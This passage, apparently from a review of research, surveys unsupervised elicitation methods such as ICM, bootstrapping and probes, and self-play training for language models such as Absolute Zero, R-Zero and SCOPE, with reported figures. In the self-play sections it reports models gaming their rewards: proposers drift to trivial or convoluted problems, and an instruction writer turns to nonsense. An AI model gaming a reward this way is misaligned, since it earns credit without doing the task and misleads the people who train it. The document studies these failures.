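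The algorithm then compares the new score with the old one and keeps any change that raises it. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a temperature that falls from 10 during the search. Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape a poor starting point. For example, when α = 50, adding a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5.3 if the other predictions don't change. The algorithm would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time after a thousand steps. By then, a new label is unlikely to be kept unless it makes the other labels easier to predict.

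### What models learned from their own labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 base models on three sets of 2,000 to 2,600 training claims. For GSM8K, the models judged whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. For TruthfulQA, they judged claims about common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, they compared pairs of chat responses. The table shows accuracy on new claims after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

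| Task | No training | ICM labels | Answer key or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels scored within about a point of training on the answer key. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels, but each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The model's labels were therefore more useful than a single annotator's for predicting what a group would prefer, but this doesn't show that the model had better judgment than the group.

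Models also did clearly better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels in which Wen and colleagues had placed the mistakes at random. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

They then tested ICM on a task at which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify which the man wrote. Five human annotators achieved 60% accuracy, while ICM reached 80%, about the same as using the true labels. Human labels would have limited the model here, much as weak demonstrations limited the password-locked models.

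Wen and colleagues designed a test that they intended ICM to fail. They defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model could surely find the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that the researchers were looking for it. ICM can only bring out ideas that the model already connects with the question, so it can't discover somebody's private taste. It would also miss a research group's unusual but good ideas about which experiments matter.

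The most ambitious test was to train a chat assistant. The base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. Because so many long responses would not fit in one prompt, Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest. They trained a reward model on the final labels to score responses, then used its scores to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

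The two assistants were about equally good on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored their responses. In the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report a stronger result on a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

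When Wen and colleagues tested the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 good human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult test sets, the human-label model reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. But training on ICM's labels beat training on only 512 human labels by 6% on average. That comparison may be closer to open-ended research, where expert judgments are expensive and unlabelled examples are plentiful.

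### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Much of ICM's success may not depend on its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on the same tasks in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Putting two randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. These examples mostly show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer, since random labels can't teach it what is true.

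Formatting also caused some of the gap. The original prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number, although the task called for "True" or "False". Removing the space improved accuracy, so the table somewhat understates how well the untrained models could do these tasks. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% without examples, compared with the roughly 65% reported by Wen and colleagues, which leaves much less for ICM to elicit.

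The most useful addition was *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model's labels for each batch of claims become examples in the prompt for the next. When Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions after each round, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning with the same approach recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

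Bootstrapping also needs far less compute. ICM rechecks its existing labels whenever it considers a new one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took hours on four powerful GPUs to label 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labeling 256 claims. Someone without an answer key would not have known to stop at the peak. They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels, because its consistency rule used the answer key to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. For example, four false answers might name London, Rome, Moscow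 and Saint Petersburg as the largest European city that is not a seat of national government. The rule requires the model to give all four the same label, and since they can't all be true, marking them all false is the easy choice. The leak probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

The comparison changed when the training set grew from 2,000 claims to about 30,000. Training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell almost to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger sets of correct labels taught the models something new, which a model's own labels could not do. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

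### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

These tasks also suit unsupervised methods unusually well. Their training sets contain roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and no other pattern in the data stands out more than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these advantages. They tested bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of *probes*, which read a judgment from a network's internal signals instead of its written answer. They did not test ICM or any fine-tuning method, but bootstrapped prompting is a reasonable stand-in because it often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

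To create a distracting pattern, Canavan and colleagues added a line to each maths problem saying that a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that a professor's opinion does more harm because it stands out more to the model.

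More natural patterns misled the methods even when the prompt stated the task plainly. When the researchers asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even though the prompt asked only about explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on the comments, but it failed on the political statements.

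In research plans, the obvious pattern might be a confident tone or a fashionable topic. A model could learn to prefer plans with that pattern, and ICM's penalty would not catch this, because always preferring the more confident plan need not produce any contradiction.

*Imbalanced training sets* are a problem when the examples that matter are rare. Canavan and colleagues gave the methods sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded malware. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 75%.

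A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger did better, at 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model. The same approach reached only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on an easy task with known answers and hoping that the skill carries over is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Imbalance was not always harmful. On maths problems, some probes did as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, though they did worse with only correct ones.

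The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but most methods were about equally confident in both. Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. It had applied a coherent rule to questions that called for uncertainty. A model's firm preference about a research programme may be equally uninformative if experts disagree about it.

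Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies: combining many different probes, and mixing unsupervised training with an easy labelled task. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. For example, one combination of probes avoided the political pattern but not the toxicity one. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most want unsupervised methods when they have no answers to check them against.

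### Predicting a judge's scores

Essays and advice are rarely just true or false, so a model may need to grade them on a scale. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan et al., 2026) tested whether a base model can predict the scores another model will give its answers. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored answers to open-ended requests from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Qwen3-4B-Base saw a few examples of the scoring format, then answered similar requests and predicted its own scores.

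Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy, which they call calibration, as (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error over the five scores. It equals 1 if every prediction is right. Before any training, the model scored 0.63 on their main test, a typical error of about 1.8 points. On two sets of harder requests it scored about 0.5, a typical error of more than 2.5 points.

They then trained it on 160 requests, alternating between reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and accurate score predictions together, and fine-tuning on the judge's actual scores, which trained only the predictions. Calibration rose to 0.73, an error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 0.675 with about 5,000 requests. Improving this much from so few examples suggests that the model already had a good part of the skill, though it went through the 160 requests fifteen times and still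 needed the judge's scores throughout.

The scores before training are harder to interpret. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 6, 7 or 8, a model that always predicts 7 is off by at most one point on those answers, so it gets at least 0.79 on them without telling good from bad. Zhang and colleagues also report that the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most likely choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but a model that always listed the five most common scores could also beat 50%. The results after training are stronger evidence, because the model's predictions stayed accurate for answers with very low and very high scores, where the untrained model did worse.

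The improvement held up when Claude and Gemini models did the scoring instead of GPT-5.4, so the trained model had learned more than the habits of a single judge. A Llama model improved in the same way. However, all the judges were language models, which may share biases, and nobody compared the predictions with human opinions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could use its predictions to choose the best of several answers, but they have yet to test this. That test would matter most for research plans, because a model that predicts average marks well may still be unable to identify the strongest of its ten best plans.

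### A homework exercise that nobody could check

In April 2026, Daniel Filan gave readers a small problem of this kind in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*. Claude Opus 4.6 kept making mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from near the start of an Ancient Greek textbook, but corrected them when Filan hinted at what was wrong. Readers who knew no Greek had to get a correct answer from the same model without knowing what to ask about. Filan eventually offered $100 and a textbook as a prize.

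The mistakes were in the accents, which change depending on the neighbouring words. For example, *nêsos* ("island") gains a second accent before the word for "is". Filan had good reason to think Opus 4.6 could apply the rules, because it got all the accents right when Filan translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back into Greek.

Filan (2026) reports in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* that readers made just over twenty submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Readers typically either told the model to check its work or had it write many answers and choose the best. Filan's impression is that these methods did worse on average than the plain prompt. The model almost never identified accents as something to check, and for some words it never produced the right form, so there was no correct answer to choose. Ryan Greenblatt spent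 about $100 on a system of several agents told to review the work carefully, and it also failed.

Checking the answer with other models didn't help. One reader got an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and had Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini session check it. They all approved it, although one word lacks an accent that Filan's rules require. Their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was correct, because they could all miss the same error.

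A person who knew no Greek could have used one clue. The exercise printed the word for "letters" with an extra accent before "are", but several failed answers omitted that accent in the same phrase one sentence earlier. Comparing the two would have revealed an inconsistency, similar to the contradictions ICM looks for. But a general instruction to look for mistakes did not lead the model to compare accents.

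Filan suggests that it would have been better to have the model fill in the blanks, translate the result into English and then translate it back into Greek, since it wrote correct accents when it composed Greek freely. Nobody is known to have tried this during the challenge. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released slightly over a week after the challenge began, solved the exercise on the first attempt once Filan turned on its reasoning mode. Readers had repeatedly failed to get the earlier model to solve it. This is a single exercise, but it is a rare case with good evidence both that a model had a skill and that sensible attempts to elicit it failed.

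### When a model's judgment can replace a check

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM and bootstrapping work. On this theory, the methods search, exactly or approximately, for the answers that are easiest to predict from one another. The pretrained model determines what counts as predictable, so it provides the guidance that labels otherwise would. The theory predicts that this works when the pretrained model closely approximates whatever produces the right answers. That condition is plausible for school maths, which has an enormous number of correct worked examples, but less so for choosing experiments, because much less text records good choices and the reasons for them.

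Reinforcement learning without an answer key depends on the same condition. A common approach is to have the model answer a question many times and reward the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer among nine independent attempts is right about 73% of the time, so rewarding it tends to improve the model. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right about 27% of the time, and the same training tends to make the model worse.

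He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that methods using a model's votes or confidence as its reward all strengthened the model's existing preferences, and that performance rose and then collapsed as training continued. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small datasets prevented the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the collapse to wrong labels. The model's majority answers became less accurate during training, and the model then learned from them. Removing the wrong labels stabilised performance, but the researchers needed the true answers to identify which labels were wrong.

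A model's own labels are therefore most useful in a short round of training, to bring out a judgment that is already mostly right. Before relying on them, people would need some evidence that the judgment is right, but getting it takes far fewer expert labels than training does. If experts compared 100 pairs of research plans and agreed with 80 of the model's choices, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 70% and 90%. Some pairs should match a good plan that has an obvious weakness, such as clumsy writing, with a polished plan that has a bad idea. Otherwise, a model could pass by preferring polished writing.

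Such a test is possible when good judgments are expensive but experts can make them. It doesn't help with questions on which experts disagree. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgments partly because people's moral views differ so much that a correct set of labels is hard to build. That disagreement also makes it hard to check whether the model's labels are right. They might be coherent because the model has good moral judgment, or because it has adopted one of several coherent moral outlooks.

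## How self-play trains a model, and why it stalls

ICM trains a model on its own labels, but people still have to supply the claims it labels. In self-play, the model also produces the problems it practises on, so in principle it never runs out of them. *LongZero* (2026) traces this kind of training back to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

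Go suits self-play because its rules determine the winner, so every game ends with a reliable reward that takes very little compute to calculate. The opponent also improves along with the learner, because it is a copy of the learner. The rules limit how one player can make the game hard for the other. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, point out that an opponent in a game can't stay challenging without getting better. A question in ordinary language can be hard because it takes careful thought, but also because it is badly worded or has no answer, and there are no fixed rules for telling these cases apart.

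### The proposer and the solver

In place of the rules of Go, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer that runs programs. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. The computer runs the program on that input and records the output as the answer key. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs.

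The same model then acts as solver: it sees part of this record and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds up the digits of the result, so 96 becomes 192 and then 12. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input (deduction), find an input that produces 12 (abduction), or write the program from a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs (induction). For abduction, 69 would also be correct, because the computer checks an answer by running the program on it, and 69 also produces 12.

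The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. To reward the proposer, Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each problem several times and calculate its success rate, r:

proposer reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A problem earns nothing if the solver always gets it right or never does. Otherwise, harder problems earn more.

The researchers started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Self-play then raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average across programming and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model in the comparison had trained on 57,000 maths problems and scored 48.6%. Most of the improvement was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to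 13.2 with 14 billion. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, so the gain depends a lot on what the model learned in pretraining.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the computer's check. They start with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that proposes maths problems and a Solver that attempts them, and train the copies in turn. The Solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer stands in for the correct one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give the Challenger's reward as

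proposer reward = min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

where s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The first part reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the attempts agree. The penalty lowers the reward for problems that are worded like others in the same batch.

To compare the two rewards, suppose the solver makes eight attempts to double 96 and add up the digits of the result. The correct answer is 12, and a solver that forgets to double would answer 15. Four of the eight attempts give the same answer.

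| The solver's eight answers | Absolute Zero's proposer reward | R-Zero's proposer reward, before any penalty | Answer R-Zero treats as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 12, two say 15, two say other things | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Four say 15, two say 12, two say other things | 0.75 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Four say 15, nobody says 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 |

The two methods behave alike when the majority answer is right. When most attempts share a mistake, Absolute Zero still rewards the solver for answering 12, while R-Zero trains it to answer 15. R-Zero also rewards the Challenger most when half the solver's attempts disagree with the majority, which steers it towards problems on which the vote is not very reliable.

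The exact shape of the reward may matter less than expected. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward of 1 − 2|r − 0.5|, and final accuracy fell by 2%. This reward peaks when the success rate r is one half, similar to R-Zero's, which peaks at half agreement.

Other researchers still train models on games. SPIRAL has a language model play zero-sum games against itself, in the hope that the reasoning carries over to other tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven maths tests from 42.6% to 47.0%. Absolute Zero reached 46.4% and R-Zero 49.1%. Scoring the model by a game's clear rules therefore helped about as much as scoring it by running programs, at least on these tests.

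### Gains that fade after a few rounds

Most of R-Zero's gain comes in the first round of training. On the *R-Zero* project page, scores for the same 4-billion-parameter model rise from 42.6% to 48.1% in that round, then to 48.4% and 49.1% in the next two. When Li and colleagues continued to a fifth round, the average fell to 42.9%, almost back to where it started. An 8-billion-parameter version fell less, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

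Dineen and colleagues also ran R-Zero for five rounds, but they trained the solver on the answer that the proposer supplied with each problem instead of the majority vote. The smaller model kept its gain, while the larger one finished only half a point above its untrained score. Both teams found that self-play could end with very little improvement, but they used different settings and tests, so it is hard to say which size of model is more at risk.

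A self-play loop can fail by producing trivial problems. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write programs that just return their input. A problem that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, but an invalid proposal earns a penalty of −1, so a trivial program is safer than an ambitious one that might crash. Absolute Zero also saves every valid program, whether or not it earned a reward, and shows the proposer some of them as examples. These features may help trivial problems spread.

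Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's problems became too easy almost immediately. Their difficulty measure, based on the solver's accuracy, rose from 0.50 to 0.86 between the first and second rounds for the 4-billion-parameter model. The method discards problems that score above 0.7 as too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems were in the usable range.

Many of the usable problems came with wrong answers. The proposer's answers were right 56% to 81% of the time in the first round, depending on the run, but only about 32% to 39% by the last. Dineen and colleagues blame R-Zero's measure of difficulty, which is how much the solver's answers disagree, because it can't distinguish hard problems from ones that make no sense. Judging by their own figures, though, most of the wrong answers were probably to problems that did make sense. GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 of the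 larger model's last 510 usable problems to be well posed, yet it got the same answer as the proposer on only 163.

These were the proposer's answers, so the figures don't directly measure how often a majority vote is wrong. But training on majority votes can reinforce shared mistakes, and He, Zuo and colleagues saw such training collapse even when people supplied the questions.

### Why variety shrinks

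Once a proposer finds a type of problem that earns a high reward, it can keep producing that type with small changes. R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to prevent this, but it compares only the wording of problems within the current batch. It can therefore miss that a problem about chickens and rabbits needs the same algebra as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether new problems repeated earlier ones, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run. R-Zero's penalty fell during the same period, as if the problems were becoming more varied.

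The R-Diverse method translates each problem into a short program that would solve it and penalises the proposer when the program resembles one from any earlier round. It also mixes some old problems into the solver's training. The share of repeated problems fell only from 59% to 53%, but this was enough to prevent the decline, and the smaller model's maths average kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6%.

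Dineen and colleagues used a cruder method called *vocabulary dropout*. For each batch, they blocked the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its tokens, apart from a few needed for formatting. This keeps the proposer from settling on a fixed template, because some of the template's words will soon be blocked. With 25% of tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8% on maths tests, compared with 39.4% for ordinary R-Zero. The smaller model gained only one point with 15% blocked and lost almost two with 25%.

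To separate the effect of variety from that of wrong answers, they took only the problems from the final round of the 8-billion-parameter runs whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. Ordinary R-Zero's problems raised the model's average score from 30.1% to 38.2%, and the more varied problems raised it to 41.3%. So variety helps even when the answers are right. The 8-point gain from the ordinary problems also shows that a narrow set can still teach or elicit a lot in a model that hasn't seen it.

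A reliable check doesn't prevent the stall either. *SQL-Zero* (Pedrozo, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn English questions into SQL, the language used to query databases. The proposer writes a query and a matching question, and running the query on a real database gives the answer. This confirms what the query returns, but not that the question asks for the same thing. On the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.1% to 57.4% in the first round, then to 58.0% and 58.4% in the next two. Pedrozo and colleagues treat differences below about two points as inconclusive, so they count only the first gain as clear. On unfamiliar databases, the model's score went from 82.2% to 82.4% in the first round, then fell to about 80%.

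Their measurements count against the simplest explanation of stalling, that problems drift steadily towards the trivial or the impossible. The share of problems that were hard but solvable fell from 30% to 20% in the second round, then recovered to 27%. Variety did decline, and of the 60,000 candidates a smaller model's proposer wrote in its third round, only 7,084 remained after the researchers removed invalid and duplicate ones. The solver's *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices, also fell from 0.34 to about 0.06. A solver with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so its attempts at a problem are mostly all right or all wrong, and reinforcement learning has little to compare. Each model was trained only once, and Pedrozo and colleagues don't claim to know which of these changes caused the plateau.

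Chae and colleagues saw entropy fall in Absolute Zero as well, though it fell less when they trained only the solver. But a solver can outgrow a proposer that never changes. When Pedrozo and colleagues used an untrained proposer with their larger model, the problems were so easy that the solver often got all eight attempts right, and its accuracy dropped below the starting level within 75 training steps.

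Liu and colleagues argue that these failures all happen because the loop keeps producing data without producing more that the model can learn. They measure *learnable information* in much the same way as EDL, but test the finished model on its training data instead of new data. Trivial problems score low because the model can already predict them, and random problems also score low. In a small self-play experiment on Absolute Zero's three types of task, learnable information rose and fell from round to round when it should have grown.

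They propose making the proposer and checker improve whenever the solver does, giving the model more parameters or thinking time as training goes on, and having it look for outside material to build problems from. They haven't shown that a system with all three keeps improving. They also acknowledge that their measure is new and that learnable data isn't necessarily useful, since a model could learn a lot about the quirks of badly designed problems.

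### Practising for problems the model can't solve

The most substantial attempt to keep self-play going is Self-Guided Self-Play, which Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. The method starts with a fixed set of hard problems. The proposer then writes easier problems that are the right difficulty for the model and might also help it solve the hard ones.

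They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They used 3,323 theorem statements, ranging from school to undergraduate maths. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained heavily on Lean with reinforcement learning.

In each round, the *Solver* makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each one it has never proved, the *Conjecturer* writes a simpler, related theorem, and the Solver attempts that too. The *Guide* scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is stated. The Conjecturer's reward is

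reward = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 0 if the Solver never proves the new theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the Solver's success rate. Because the two parts are multiplied, a theorem of ideal difficulty earns little if the Guide rates it as irrelevant or messy.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to earn rewards by writing needlessly complicated theorems. Late in training, over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The Solver had more provable theorems to train on than it did with the Guide, but it solved fewer of the original ones.

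The Guide contributed fairly little, however. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Aiming at particular unsolved theorems seems to matter more. When they removed both the Guide and the link to unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

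The method also depends on the Solver's training algorithm. With CISPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the Solver's entropy collapsed, and the Solver proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the result was essentially the same as using CISPO without self-play. The entropy stayed stable with an algorithm that trained the Solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved at most half the time.

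After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version could with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which trained on these theorems, made about 1,600 attempts at each, and got credit for any it proved along the way. The result shows that extensive practice can make up for a roughly hundredfold difference in size on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show how the two models would compare on new ones.

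### Past the base model, or only more reliable?

Absolute Zero appears mainly to make existing ability more reliable. Chae and colleagues used pass@k to compare trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their base models. The trained models did better with few attempts but worse with many, as in much research on ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does. The large maths gain from practising only on programs also looks more like elicitation than teaching, though following programs step by step could have taught the model to calculate more carefully.

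Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't give a model solutions to which the base model assigns no probability. This limit rules out little in practice, because almost no solution has a probability of exactly zero. The practical question is whether self-play can reach solutions that the model would otherwise need an impractical number of attempts to find.

Self-Guided Self-Play gives the best evidence that self-play can prove theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved after about 4 million attempts. Self-play eventually proved almost 10% of them, though it had about 8 million attempts. The extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because self-play also did better than repeatedly sampling from the untrained model.

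Easier problems can help by providing rewards when a model fails every attempt at a harder one. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in a million attempts. It will almost certainly fail all of its first 1,600 attempts and learn nothing. If it can prove a simpler version once in twenty attempts, it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in each round of eight attempts. If practice on the simpler version raises its chance on the original to one in a thousand, it will probably prove the original within another 1,600 attempts.

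In Li and Liu's terms, this counts as creating capability. Training on millions of attempts, each checked by a computer, is not a modest change, so the result is weak evidence that the ability was latent in the sense of being easy to bring out. The model may still have had all the pieces beforehand and only needed to learn to combine them.

It does hint at a different latent ability. The Guide started as the same small model as the Solver and wasn't trained to judge which theorems were useful, yet its scores kept the Conjecturer from producing convoluted ones. Choosing a good stepping stone is a simple form of research taste. However, Bailey and colleagues supplied some of that taste by reading the theorems from a long trial run and rewriting the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini so that it would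 give its scores in the right format.

All of this relied on Lean. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that models improve themselves most where the check is strongest. Formal proof checkers ranked highest and a model's assessment of its own work ranked lowest. Lean also made the Conjecturer's job easier, because it could check a proof of any theorem the Conjecturer wrote. A proposer that set research or writing tasks would also have to invent the marking scheme, and a bad scheme would give it another way to earn rewards without teaching the solver anything useful.

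## Does self-play work without checkable answers?

Lean can check a proof, and a computer can run Absolute Zero's programs, but neither can measure how good an essay is. Self-play on open-ended tasks therefore needs a judge, which has to be a copy of the model being trained if researchers don't want to rely on people or a stronger model. If the judge rates writing highly because it sounds confident, the solver will learn to sound confident, and nothing in the loop will correct the error.

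An early attempt, *Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions and then follow them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. The instruction writer got a higher reward when the answers scored badly, which eventually led it to write nonsense. The researchers countered this by having the model also rate the quality of each exchange. The model got better at following instructions, but most of the guidance still came from a reward model that other people had trained.

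Later methods try to give the judge an advantage over the solver, so that its scores tell the solver something new.

### A judge that has read the source

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, gave the judge a document that the solver doesn't see. They started with three copies of one model: a Challenger that sets tasks, a Solver that attempts them and a Judge whose weights never change. Each round has these steps:

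1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. It may be a question that needs a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The Judge rejects tasks that are ambiguous or have little to do with the article. For the rest, it uses the article to write a rubric of at least three yes-or-no criteria.
3. The Solver, which sees only the task, searches Wikipedia and writes eight answers.
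4. The Judge scores each answer by the share of criteria it meets.
5. The Challenger earns most when the average score is one half, and nothing when it is 0 or 1.
6. The trained Challenger writes new tasks, and the Solver trains on those where its average score is between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose the article is about a bridge that opened two years late because a flood destroyed its first pier. The Challenger asks why the bridge was late, and one criterion requires the answer to mention the flood. Because the article serves largely as an answer key, the Judge only has to check whether the answer mentions the flood, which it can do even if it is no better at research than the Solver.

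Kwan and colleagues express this advantage as a difference between two uncertainties:

gap = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d)

Here q is the task, d is the document, G is the rubric and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain someone is about the criteria after seeing only the task, and the second is how uncertain they are after reading the document too. If the task reveals all the criteria, the gap between the two terms is zero and the Solver has nothing to find out. But a large gap doesn't mean the missing information is worth finding. A criterion that required the birthplace of the bridge's engineer would widen the gap without making answers any better.

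The quality of the criteria matters more than the skill of the model that applies them. When Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the grading model from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the trained Solver's average changed by only 0.7 points. Having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, because that model often left out facts from the article and wrote criteria that any answer on the topic would meet. The larger models wrote criteria that required specific dates, sums of money and names. Such criteria make the scores more reliable, but the scores then measure in large part whether an answer contains the right facts.

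The table gives average scores on eight open-ended tests, including research reports, research plans, health advice and creative writing. The last column gives scores for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated tasks, with rubrics from stronger models.

| Model | Before training | After SCOPE | After training on curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
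| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

Self-play did about as well as the curated tasks, and its gains lasted longer than R-Zero's. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B improved in all six rounds and reached 44.8, though the gain per round shrank from about 2 points to 0.4. The Challenger had to keep learning too. When it was frozen after the first round, its tasks became too easy, and the next two rounds added 0.8 points instead of 3.4.

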